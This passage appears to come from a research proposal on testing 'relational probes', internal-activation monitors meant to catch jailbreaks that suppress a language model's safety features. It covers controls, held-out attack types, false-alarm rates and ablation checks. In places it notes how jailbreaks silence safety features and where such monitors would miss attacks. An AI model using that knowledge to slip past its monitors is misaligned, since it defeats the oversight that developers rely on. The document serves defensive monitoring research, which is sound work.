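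All four versions of a prompt should have the same length, because averaging over tokens dilutes a reading when the text around a request gets longer. A feature can also fail to activate because its usual context is missing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features failed to activate even on shortened versions of their own examples. The study excluded these features and rare ones, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionary it tested. The laboratory should therefore place each harmful request in neutral text as long as the story and confirm that the safety feature still activates.

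When researchers divide the data for training and testing, they have to put all versions of a request in the same set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how models recognise hazards in construction images, kept each of its 355 matched pairs of images within one set. A probe could not succeed by recognising a scene from training, so it had to learn the relationship between the objects.

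#### Baselines and attacks

Researchers should compare the relational probes with linear probes on the full residual stream at several layers, and with one linear probe that reads all those layers together. A comparison with a small neural network of equal size would show whether explicit feature pairs help beyond making the probe more flexible. Every probe should be trained on the same labelled examples, including cases of suppression, and tuned with the same effort. Otherwise a relational probe might do better only because its training data contained suppression, much as Jayabahu's truth probe worked on lies only after it was trained on some.

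The test also needs a type of attack that is absent from every probe's training data. Researchers could train the probes on persona framing and semantic rewriting, test them on code obfuscation, and then rotate which type is held out. Based on the worked example, a two-reading probe should fail on an attack that lowers both readings, so results for each type matter more than an average. Because harm recognition can return during the response, researchers should report results for the prompt and the first response tokens separately.

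#### False alarms

AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that no developer would use. A deployed monitor has to work at a very low false-alarm rate, so the main result should be the share of held-down cases that each probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. Measuring that rate precisely takes many harmless prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1% means about 10 false alarms, and chance would typically shift that count by about 3. With 100,000 prompts, the count would be about 100, give or take 10.

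The cut-off has to come from harmless prompts that are separate from the test set but resemble the traffic the monitor will face. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* warns that a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. The harmless prompts should include plenty of ordinary fiction and questions that merely sound dangerous, since a probe for disguised harm is most likely to misclassify these. Samanta and colleagues report both their target false-positive rate (1%) and the rate they got (1.09%), so readers can check that the comparison is fair.

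#### Causal confirmation

When a probe flags a prompt, the researchers should ablate the suppressor it identifies and see whether the safety feature becomes active. They can use the planted connection to predict how much activity should return. They should repeat the ablation on matched prompts where the safety feature receives too little input to activate even without suppression, and where it should therefore stay inactive. They should also ablate equally active features that have no connection to the safety feature. Finally, they should check whether the model's response changes, since a feature can become active without affecting the output.

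The experiment should then move to an unmodified model. Swain and Dutta's validated features would be a reasonable starting point, because amplifying their suppressors reduced their activity. Here the labels have to come from the intervention, so a feature counts as suppressed on a jailbreak prompt if removing its suppressors restores its activity and the controls do not. These labels would be less certain than those in the planted model, but they would come from suppression the model learned by itself.

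### Results that would count against relational probes

A tie with the linear baselines would be the most damaging result for relational probes. If a linear probe trained on the same data caught as many suppressed cases at the same false-alarm rate, and did as well on unseen attacks, developers would have no reason to add products or gaps. It would be more useful to include suppressed cases in the training data of their existing probes. A tie is quite plausible, because a weighted sum can detect drive without activity, and because the gains on ordinary harm detection have been small.

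A relational probe could also outperform other probes without detecting suppression. If its advantage were just as large in the control copy, where the planted neurons suppress nothing relevant, it would be detecting the wording of the prompts. If the advantage disappeared on attack types missing from training, the probe would have learned to recognize the training attacks rather than the balance between features. If ablating the suppressors on flagged prompts rarely activated the safety feature, or activated it just as often on prompts that lacked drive, a high score would not be evidence of suppression.

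Intervention probes take a lot of computation, so an additional test is to compare them with a language model that reads the suspicious conversation using the same amount of computation. If the language model caught more attacks, an intervention probe might still be useful for research into how a jailbreak works, but not as a monitor.

Relational probes might succeed in the planted model but add nothing on real jailbreaks, and ablation would help explain why. If it showed that few of those jailbreaks involved suppressed features, the probes would work but would target something uncommon. If ablation activated safety features and the probes had missed them, the problem would be in the readings or the choice of pairs.
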